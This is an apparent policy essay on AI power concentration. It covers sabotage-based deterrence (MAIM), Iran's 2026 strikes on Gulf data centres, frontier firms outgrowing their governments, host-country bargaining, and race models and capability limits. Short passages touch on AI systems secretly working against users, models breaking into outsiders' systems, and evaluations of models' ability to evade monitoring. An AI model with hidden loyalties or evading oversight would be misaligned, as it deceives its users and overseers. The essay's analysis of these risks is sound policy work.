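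Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect more people to accept this view as officials grasp the stakes, much as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became normal policy. They also argue that a saboteur need not admit responsibility, since unexplained failures would discourage a project too. Hiding its role would reduce a government's risk of retaliation, but would also make it harder to tell the victim what to stop doing.

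If rivals were more willing to attack, each side would study the other's labs for signs of a breakthrough and might act on a false alarm. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could cause a war, but blame the race to superintelligence itself. They think agreed rules for escalation would make such a war less likely.

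Delaney, who co-wrote the earlier critique with Wildeford, has tried to estimate whether the threat would work. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70 percent. He then gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with enough sabotage to matter, and another 60 percent that the United States would back down. Together these make

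0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

This is his estimate of the chance that threats or acts of sabotage slow AI development by at least six months. Its inputs are one researcher's judgement, but even this sympathetic estimate implies that the threat is more likely to fail than to work.

### A reason to stop

Rehman and his RAND colleagues raised perhaps the most awkward objection. A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

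Suppose dominance is worth V to a country, sabotage would defeat its project with probability q, and an attack that succeeded would also do other damage H. The country does better to stop only if what it gets for stopping, B, satisfies

B > (1 − q) × V − q × H.

If V is 100, q is 0.7 and there is no other damage, the country should stop only if stopping brings it something worth more than 30. If the attack would also do damage worth 50, the right-hand side falls to −5, and the country should stop even if it gets nothing in return. A government can therefore make its threat work by promising a reward or by threatening damage well beyond the AI project. Abecassis expects MAIM to need the threat of wider damage, which he considers much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

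The obvious reward for halting an AI project is for the threatening country to halt its own. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American labs, it would probably also accept limits on its own labs. Both countries would then keep their independence, which may matter more to most Americans than world dominance. But without a way to check that the other was complying, each would be tempted to race in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would give both countries a reason to build a system for checking compliance, and that it would also enforce any agreement that followed.

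Mazarr would have the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, rather than threaten to sabotage them. Both would also protect and disperse their data centres so that an attack would gain little. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving either country a sudden chance to disarm the other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also rather make the AI industry resilient than race. This approach seems safer if the two countries stay close in AI capability. But it would do little about a runaway project, and well-protected data centres would make one harder to stop.

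### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran showed that a state would attack commercial data centres. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon sites, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region lost service. These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

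Iran's Fars news agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify how such centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, reportedly including the Claude models it used during the war. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and outsiders don't know whether the attacks disrupted any military work.

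On 3 April an Iranian general published a video threatening the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a $30 billion OpenAI project. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that Iran would attack if President Trump carried out his own threat to bomb Iranian power stations and desalination plants. By then Iran's list of targets had grown to 29 technology sites in four countries.

These events weaken one objection to MAIM, that attacking a commercial data centre is unthinkable. Iran did so in countries that merely hosted the sites. But it was already at war, so it had much less to lose from escalation than China would in peacetime, and it attacked the Gulf states rather than the American mainland.

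Iran threatened Stargate because it objected to the way its enemy was fighting, not because it wanted to slow the development of AI. It could have made the same threat against an oil refinery. Trump's threat to bomb power stations was public, so Iran could name a clear red line without anyone having to detect a dangerous training run or judge how close a lab was to superintelligence. MAIM's critics say AI lacks such a clear red line.

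The campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme are a closer precedent for MAIM, since Israel and the United States were trying to keep a rival from acquiring a technology. But Iran, unlike the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### When the project belongs to a company

MAIM assumes that whoever receives the threat can stop the project. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but he acknowledges that private companies make many of the important choices. He expects the US government to take more control if China starts attacking.

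As long as Washington can make the firm obey, a foreign threat might even help officials who want to restrain it, because they could argue that inspecting the firm's research would protect the country from attack. Abecassis describes a less hopeful possibility, in which a government lets private labs continue because it fears that any interference would ruin its chance of winning the race.

Once a firm had become too powerful for its own government to control, foreign governments would have to threaten the firm directly. Its chief executive could pause a training run within hours, without a treaty or a vote in Congress. But the firm would want to know that its competitors would stop too, and China could not promise that the other American labs would. Threatening wider damage would also work badly, because an attack on American power stations or ports would mostly hurt people who had no say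 in the firm's decisions.

The host government would probably retaliate for an attack on its own territory even if it feared the firm. The cloud data centres that labs rent may also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and a president would struggle to explain to voters why a foreign state could bomb those data centres. Washington might quietly agree to ignore covert sabotage, but a government still strong enough to make such a deal could probably cut off the firm's electricity itself. A firm that had escaped its government's control might also strike back itself, using cyberweapons its AI had developed.

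An attack could also make the firm stronger at home. In the earlier example, the government responds by raising the leading lab's share of the country's computing power from 25 to 90 percent. That may be sensible in a war between two countries, but it is close to the worst possible response if the danger is a single company becoming too powerful, because it takes chips away from the American labs most likely to catch up.

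After an attack, much would depend on whether the government or the company was in charge. If officials took over the lab while the police and army still obeyed them, the company would no longer have independent power, although China would then be racing a government to build superintelligence. But the company could set the terms if officials needed its AI to defend the country against the next attack.

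A short delay may do more to hold back a firm than a superpower. It only has to last until a competitor catches up, and on most measures the best Chinese AI models are three to seven months behind. A one-year delay that affected only the leader would be long enough. But the attacks that cause the longest modelled delays also destroy chip production, which would hold back the leader's competitors as well.

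Stealing the firm's model would be a more precise way to end its monopoly than sabotage, and wouldn't damage any data centres. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a frontier model, given labs' current security. But China would still have far less computing power than the firm to run or improve the copy.

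## Why might foreign governments side with the firm?

Almost any government can make a deal with a frontier lab, while few could sabotage one or steal its model. A country that expects its prosperity to depend on AI may think it would gain more by hosting a powerful firm than by restraining it, and several countries already compete to host such firms.

Before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Canberra in the spring of 2026, Australian officials wrote a brief for the ministers who would meet him. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released it under freedom of information law. The ministers' first aim was to encourage Anthropic to invest. They were to tell Amodei that Australia had a stable business environment and plenty of renewable energy, land and talent.

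### What each side wants

A government mainly wants access to the firm's best models, ideally before other countries get it. It may also want data centres on its own territory, so that its citizens' data stays there. OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, offered both at its launch, along with a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and a shared fund for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). Data centres also bring construction jobs, though they employ few people once running.

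A firm can also help a country defend itself against hacking. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use its models to look for flaws in software. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the project has grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and that participants found over 10,000 flaws in the first month. A government whose banks and hospitals relied on such help would hesitate to confront the company.

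The firm needs electricity and land. According to the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, Anthropic was interested in building up to 5 gigawatts of data centres in New South Wales, three times the capacity of all the data centres in Australia. Firms also want capital. OpenAI expects its partner countries to invest in Stargate, its American-led data-centre project. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, was one of Stargate's first four investors.

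A firm that partners with a government can also get a say in its rules. The Australian department consulted Anthropic while drafting its expectations of data-centre developers, and at a meeting on 12 March 2026 it agreed to send the company a draft. The government published the expectations on 23 March, and Anthropic promised on 1 April to follow them. Governments often consult the companies they regulate, and Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026) reports that the company has lobbied Australian officials to change copyright law to help with training AI. But the government has ruled out the changes Anthropic would need to train models there, according to Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’*.

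### Announced and built

OpenAI launched its programme to partner with governments on AI infrastructure in May 2025, with the goal of ten projects. The company and the partner governments would share the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said the company would also work with countries that could not afford data centres as large as the United Arab Emirates'. OpenAI coordinates the programme with the US government, so a country that joins remains subject to US influence.

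The largest project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which Iran threatened to attack in April 2026. G42, a technology group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Its planned capacity is 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The chips need American export licences, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42. Leicht budgets about 3 million chips and 5.5 gigawatts for an allied lab. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would use about 64 megawatts, or about a third of the first stage.

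OpenAI has put its Stargate projects in Britain and Norway on hold, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*. It also has a preliminary agreement with the data-centre operator NEXTDC for a campus in western Sydney, according to Austrade's *Global AI leaders bet on Australia’s success*.

Anthropic's agreements with governments began with research and safety. Its memorandum with Australia covers AI safety, economic data, skills and energy planning, and the company added A$3 million in partnerships with research institutions (Anthropic, 2026). The *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) has no legal effect, gives the company no preference in government contracts and leaves Australia free to make similar deals with others.

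On 17 June Anthropic (2026) announced a similar agreement on AI safety with South Korea's science ministry. The American export order of 12 June was still in force, so South Koreans could not use Anthropic's two best models. The ministry evidently still thought it was worth having a relationship with the company.

Anthropic leased its first Australian data centre in September, on a campus that the Singaporean developer Zerra DC plans to build in Queensland. *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia* (Oladimeji, 2026) puts the cost of the whole campus at more than A$31 billion (about US$22 billion). *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力* (李) gives its planned capacity as 2.16 gigawatts. At Leicht's ratio, that would be enough for nearly 1.2 million chips.

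| Project | Planned size | Who builds or owns the site | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt; $30 billion | G42 | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Stargate Norway | 230 megawatts | Nscale and Aker | On hold |
| Stargate UK | 8,000 chips at first, perhaps 31,000 later | Nscale | On hold |
| OpenAI in Sydney | A$7 billion | NEXTDC | Preliminary agreement |
| Anthropic in Queensland | Up to 2.16 gigawatts for the whole campus; over A$31 billion | Zerra DC | Lease signed; opening in stages from 2027 |

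Politicians often call such projects sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a country can control, or claims to control, without another state's permission. The June order set off what *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a rush for sovereign AI.

A government that hosts a data centre controls only the building and its electricity, so it can stop a service but has much less power to keep one going. The UAE could cut off power to the Stargate campus or seize the machines, but OpenAI could stop its models from running there, and the US government could order it to do so or refuse to license replacement chips. Australia could close the Queensland site, but it could not keep Claude running without Anthropic. If it managed to seize a copy of the model, the copy would be out of date within months.

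### Austria's invitation

In late June 2026 Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, urging member states to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* presents the proposal as a way to counter American efforts to block foreign access to AI. Pröll offered the company legal certainty, capital and access to the European market.

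According to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), the letter did not specify whether Anthropic would set up a subsidiary, store European data in the EU, sell Europeans a stake or do something else. Pröll himself expected people to doubt that the idea could work.

The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called Austria's proposal unrealistic, arguing that Anthropic was deeply patriotic and that President Trump would probably retaliate if it moved. But it said Europe had some leverage, because American sales alone might not pay for the labs' training runs and data centres.

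Washington lifted its export controls two days after news of the letter broke, which removed much of the urgency, but the EU was still waiting for some of the access it had been promised. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the European Commission said on 1 July that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not yet have access to Mythos, despite Anthropic's invitation to use it, and that the Commission would "intensify" its talks with the company.

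Two weeks later a committee of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic. The committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Greenberg said the company would keep working with the US government on a framework that gave customers and other governments more predictability. White reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, told Politico the hearing had made clear that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

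Anthropic is still an American company, and its response to the June order suggests that it wanted to settle with Washington far more than it wanted to move abroad. But sixteen days after the order, a member of an allied government offered it a home. A firm in a more serious dispute with its own government could expect similar offers and might have more reason to accept one.

### Foreign data centres as a bargaining chip

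A firm might become more independent of its own government without moving its headquarters. If it ran enough of its computing abroad, it could survive the closure of its data centres at home, so its government would have less to threaten it with. Governments that depended on the foreign sites might also take its side.

When the Australian officials wrote their brief, Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States. It has since started hiring data-centre contract staff in London and Sydney. Olivia Shen of the USSC thinks it makes sense for the company to diversify, given uncertain regulation and local opposition to data centres in the United States. Sites built for these ordinary business reasons could still become useful in a dispute with Washington.

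A firm with a larger share of its computing power abroad has less to lose by defying its home government. Suppose the firm's value is proportional to the computing power it can use, and its home government can close everything on its own territory. If a fraction f of the firm's computing is abroad, defiance costs it 1 − f of its value, so it should obey any order that would cost it less than that. With all its computing at home, it should obey almost any order. With 20 percent abroad, it should still obey an order that would cost it 79 percent of its value. Once 60 percent is abroad, it should refuse any order that would cost it more than 40 percent.

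Even these figures overstate the firm's independence, because its home government can restrict its operations abroad. The order of 12 June applied to foreigners anywhere, so a data centre in Queensland could not have served Fable or Mythos to Australians. Washington can also refuse to license replacement chips, which every data centre needs within a few years. If it could disable half of the foreign capacity in this way, a firm with 20 percent of its capacity abroad would keep only 10 percent.

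Anthropic's founders and most of its researchers also live in the United States, where they could face criminal penalties for breaking an export order. The firm's foreign data centres may also be badly suited to research. The Queensland site will mainly process customers' requests, according to 李, and Australia's copyright law is an obstacle to training there. The firm could switch the chips to research if it had to, but it would need permission from the Australian government, which has so far refused to change that law.

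For now, these ties easily outweigh anything a firm gains from sites abroad. They would weaken if AI systems took over the research, because the firm could run those systems in any country with enough electricity and would need far fewer of the people Washington could prosecute. They would weaken further if the firm learned to make its own chips. A host government that wanted to keep its advantage over the firm would have to track where the firm's computing power was, as well as how much there was.

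### Splitting two countries

A foreign government might understand all this and still help the firm, because refusing would give another country the advantage. Suppose two similar countries want a dominant firm to accept independent inspections. If both refuse to buy its AI until it agrees, it gives in, and each country gains $60 billion from safe access on good terms. If only one holds out, it gains nothing, while the other buys early and gains $80 billion because its companies have AI that their foreign competitors lack. If both buy early, neither has that advantage and the inspections never happen, so each gains only $20 billion.

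| Gains in billions of dollars | B holds out | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds out** | A 60, B 60 | A 0, B 80 |
| **A signs** | A 80, B 0 | A 20, B 20 |

Country A does better by signing, whether or not B signs. It gets 80 instead of 60 if B holds out, and 20 instead of 0 if B signs. The same is true for B, so both sign and get 20 each, although each would have got 60 if neither had signed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The firm gets both countries to sign without threatening either, and it gives up almost nothing by granting them early access.

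The firm's power to split the countries comes from how much early access is worth. If P is the value of ordinary access, E is the extra value of having it alone, and R is what each country gains from holding out together, then a country is tempted to break ranks when

P + E > R.

Here P is 20, E is 60 and R is 60. If E were only 30, a country that signed alone would get 50, less than the 60 it would get if both countries held out. The coalition could then survive, but only if its members trusted each other. Country A would gain nothing by holding out alone, so it should hold out only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

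In that case the firm could still break the coalition by persuading each country that the other was about to sign. Secret talks would make this easier. When Australian officials sent round a new draft of their memorandum in March 2026, they attached a confidentiality deed. Such deeds are routine in business, but they also keep other governments from finding out what a firm has offered.

The two countries could protect themselves by agreeing on a penalty of more than $20 billion for signing alone, as long as they could enforce it. They might also be able to rely on the future. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and a betrayal ends the coalition for good. A country that signs alone gains an extra 20 this year but loses 40 in every later year. If it gives each year a weight w relative to the year before, it should hold out when

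40 × w / (1 − w) > 20,

which is true whenever w is above one-third. Governments are short-sighted, but most care about next year more than that. However, w also depends on whether there will be another chance to bargain. If a government thought there was a 70 percent chance that the firm would be beyond anyone's control within a year, w could be no higher than 0.3, and it should sign now. Coalitions of this kind are therefore likeliest to break when the firm is growing fastest.

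Competing suppliers can remove the problem. Suppose another firm sells a nearly equal model to anyone. A country that holds out against the first firm can buy from the second and gain 20, whatever its neighbour does. Signing with the first firm before its neighbour does adds perhaps 5, because the neighbour has something almost as good, so the country gets 25 instead of 60. If its neighbour has already signed, the country loses nothing by holding out.

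The real market at the end of 2026 looks more like this second case. Claude Fable 5.2 led Epoch's index alone for about a week in November before an OpenAI model caught up, and a week of early access is worth little to a country.

But buying from two American labs gives little protection against Washington. The Decoder says the US government blocked or delayed foreigners' access to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in June. Xiaoyin Qu, an AI investor, suggests that European companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own hardware. The Decoder objects that this replaces one dependence with another, since Chinese developers could change their licences or stop publishing their best models. That is a real risk for future models, though a company could keep running the copies it already had.

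### What a host country gains

Partnerships could also make the firm easier to restrain. In the 1970s the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". A mining company can demand good terms before it builds a mine, because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has spent the money, the government can raise taxes or tighten the rules, and the company has to accept the change.

The same shift could happen with data centres. According to Dunya News, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in August that his government would seek national minimum standards for their water and energy use. A company with a long lease in Queensland could not easily avoid those standards. But a data centre ties its owner down less than a mine does. A firm can copy its models to another country within hours and, if the government allows it, ship out the chips, which lose much of their value within a few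 years anyway.

Foreign data centres would matter most if a firm stopped obeying the US government, because the host countries could still cut off the electricity. If four partner countries each hosted 10 percent of the firm's computing power, together they could shut down 40 percent of it. But if those countries sided with the firm, the data centres would protect it from the US government. The effect of the data centres would therefore depend on how much the host countries relied on the firm by then.

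Partnerships spread the use of AI more than the ability to build it. OpenAI for Countries offers customised ChatGPT rather than the weights behind it, and using a frontier model teaches civil servants little about how to train one. The buildings and power lines built for a partnership would remain useful if the firm left, since the host could run an open-weight model there on any chips it kept or bought. Governments may also learn more about frontier AI through these partnerships. Anthropic has promised to share findings about new capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which could help the Australian government notice if the company was pulling ahead of its competitors. But the promise isn't legally binding, so Anthropic could easily drop it, and Britain's institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

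A government can get stronger commitments while the firm still needs its permission. In September, the Queensland lease still needed approval from Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board, according to 李, and Australian law lets the government attach binding conditions to such approvals. The government could require Anthropic to report how much computing power it runs at the site and to let inspectors see what the chips are doing. Anthropic could refuse and build elsewhere, but finding another site would be much harder if other countries set the same conditions.

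## Does having several strong AI developers make the outcome safer?

Power can be divided among developers, host countries or both, and each arrangement affects a firm's hold over its own government differently. For example, a firm with data centres in ten countries answers to ten governments, but all ten still depend on one developer's AI.

Having several comparable labs in one country helps that country's government most. Its military can move a contract from one lab to another, or use one lab's AI to check another's. When the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, it already had agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. But having several labs does little to protect people in other countries if the government uses all the labs to dominate those countries.

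Labs in rival countries do less to reduce either government's dependence on its own leading lab. If a Chinese lab caught up with the leading American one, Brazil or Kenya could buy from either. But the Pentagon would be very unlikely to run its systems on Chinese AI, so if the United States had only one frontier lab, it would depend on that lab as much as before. It might also be more reluctant to restrain the lab, since governments tend to protect domestic firms that face foreign rivals.

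Spreading a single firm across several countries does not create a second supplier, although its foreign data centres shift some control from its home government to the host countries.

### What a second developer protects against

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If one lab withholds its best model or raises its prices, customers can go elsewhere. If its AI turns against them, they can defend themselves with another lab's AI, provided it is nearly as good.

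Using several developers also makes it less likely that one hidden flaw compromises every system. Suppose each lab's AI has a 10 percent chance of secretly working against its users. If an army relies on one system, there is a 10 percent chance that all its AI is disloyal. If it uses three systems with independent flaws, that chance falls to 0.1 percent (0.1³), but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). Having more developers is therefore safer if the loyal systems can contain a disloyal one, but more dangerous if one disloyal system can do irreparable harm.

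The flaws are also unlikely to be independent, because labs use similar methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported in 2026 that their models had broken into outsiders' systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urges every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

### What competition costs

A lab could spend nine months on safety work and still finish first if it had a twelve-month lead, but not if it had a three-month lead. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time well.

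More labs also give thieves more targets, and a thief needs only one with poor security. Competition for customers gives more people access to powerful models. OpenAI describes the right balance of power as one in which no company or small group of companies controls the economy, and no malicious individual can easily harm millions of people. Achieving both will be difficult if attacks, such as releasing an engineered virus, turn out to be much easier than defence.

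When the labs belong to rival states, competition between them could make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of weapons, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear state that was falling behind might let AI make launch decisions. Because AI capabilities are hard to assess, both sides might also believe they would win a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a government bent on winning the race has reason to slow its competitors as well as to keep up its own pace. Each attempt gives the competitor another grievance. Merging the American labs would not remove this danger, because the rivalry with China would continue.

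### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers merging Western AGI projects into one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper compares a single project with several on racing, security and concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. But regulation could also slow that race, and competition has some safety benefits. Labs look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

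The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling Western chips could widen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might merge its own labs in response, and bureaucracy might slow the Western project. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would attract earlier and more determined attacks.

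Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger into a single project would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the expertise to expose secret loyalties in the project's AI, and the project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with. The government could let several companies adapt and resell the project's models, but it could later withdraw that permission.

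They conclude tentatively that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because of the power it would concentrate. They also list ways in which they could be wrong:

- The government might be able to protect one project from theft but not several.
- Regulation might fail to slow the race between Western labs.
- China might lack the chips to speed up in response, so a merger would widen the American lead.
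- Somebody might design reliable checks on a single project.
- The danger of AI escaping human control, or of terrible weapons spreading, might outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

The last objection matters most. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, but a reader who put it at 50 percent could reasonably prefer a merger. Trump's rejection of compulsory licensing in June 2026 also somewhat supports the doubt about regulation.

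A merger still looks risky for a government worried about an AI firm becoming more powerful than it is, regardless of the merger's effect on safety, because officials could no longer replace the project with a competitor. In the 80,000 Hours story, Apex AI gains its hold over the American government through this kind of joint programme.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how competition can reduce safety. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

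A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

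s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n).

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1 and there is no risk. Five teams choose s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The table adds two cases in which teams know more, still with µ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
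|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because they can tell when cutting safety would put them ahead. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. With e = 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.4. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability, which lowers the safety level the leader can maintain.

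Adding teams can sometimes make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks. When capability matters far more than risk-taking (µ = 10) and enmity is e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because a weak team then rarely wins. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

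These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, less safety always means more speed, but a lab whose unreliable AI spoiled its own research might gain no speed by reducing safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the model also harms all the teams equally. A lab that expected to bear more of the harm than its competitors, for instance through lawsuits, would have more reason to be careful.

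The model also ends when the first team builds its AI, so nobody can use a second lab's AI to defend against the first. This leaves out one of the main benefits of having several developers. The model also counts any safe win as a success, even if the winner goes on to dominate everyone. The safest developer in the model is therefore one far ahead of its rivals, because it can take every precaution and still win. The model includes fear of being dominated only as part of e, where it makes the other teams more reckless.

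### Making firms share their best AI

If that fear drives the race, governments could slow it by making defeat less harmful. In the table, halving e with five uninformed teams cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

If companies had to sell any model they use internally, as Cotra proposes, a lab that lost the race could still use the winner's AI, and governments could buy it for defence. But once a lab had automated its research, even a three-month gap between internal use and sale could leave buyers far behind. The law would have to override contract terms that stop customers from using a model's outputs to build competing models, or rival labs could buy the AI but not use it to catch up. Inspectors would need to check that customers got the same model as the company's researchers, at a price they could afford.

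Some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone, as Anthropic said of its Mythos-class models. The law could limit their sale to approved buyers, including competing labs and the government. It could also bar a lab from using a model internally until the model was safe enough to sell, which would slow the leader down.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If the leader's grew tenfold a year, competitors would get models about a year old. If it grew tenfold a month, the models would be about a month old. The second rule therefore limits the gap in capability however fast the leader improves its models.

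A lab that bought the weights could also keep using them if the leader later refused to do business with it. But every sale would create another copy to steal. Hadshar and Davidson think such measures, if well run, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, although the leader would still be hugely powerful.

Another drawback of sharing is that it makes the race closer. Suppose the leader is 0.6 ahead in capability and e, the fear of losing, is 1, so its safety level is 0.6. If sharing halves the lead, the safety level falls to 0.3, unless sharing also halves e. A sharing rule therefore makes the model's race safer only if it reduces the fear of losing by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

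### Limits that labs set together

Labs could also agree to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress before seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. By mid-September, Altman also agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

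On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal doesn't say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

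OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is the same measure on a logarithmic scale.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in November. He acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the race model, such knowledge usually makes labs take more risks. But labs also need it to check whether others are keeping an agreement, and the model leaves out this use.

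Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's scores on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, found three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't capture what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. For example, a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 for overall capability, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

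Labs could also worsen their models' perplexity scores without making the models less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give AI unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also use the wait to find better training methods, then move ahead quickly once the limit rose.

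Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last matters most for a runaway firm. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but weaker than other ways of slowing progress.

### A restraint on the leader or a cartel?

A limit on AI capability could erase a leader's advantage if it lasted long enough. Suppose labs agree to stop at 180 points on Epoch's index. The leader has 174 points, a follower has 166, and each gains 14 points a year. The leader reaches the limit after about five months and the follower after a year, when their models are then equally capable.

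The leader would still have more money, chips and customers. It could also use its existing AI to design robots and factories, so the limit would have to be set below the level of AI that would let a firm outgrow its state this way. If only American labs took part, holding the leader in place for more than about seven months could let the best Chinese labs catch up.

A firm would gain most by breaking the limit in secret. Amodei therefore proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, as supervisors do at some banks. Anthropic has committed to admitting them. They could examine models the company never sells, which foreign regulators can hardly do. A firm too powerful for its government to control could expel them, but doing so would at least warn everyone else.

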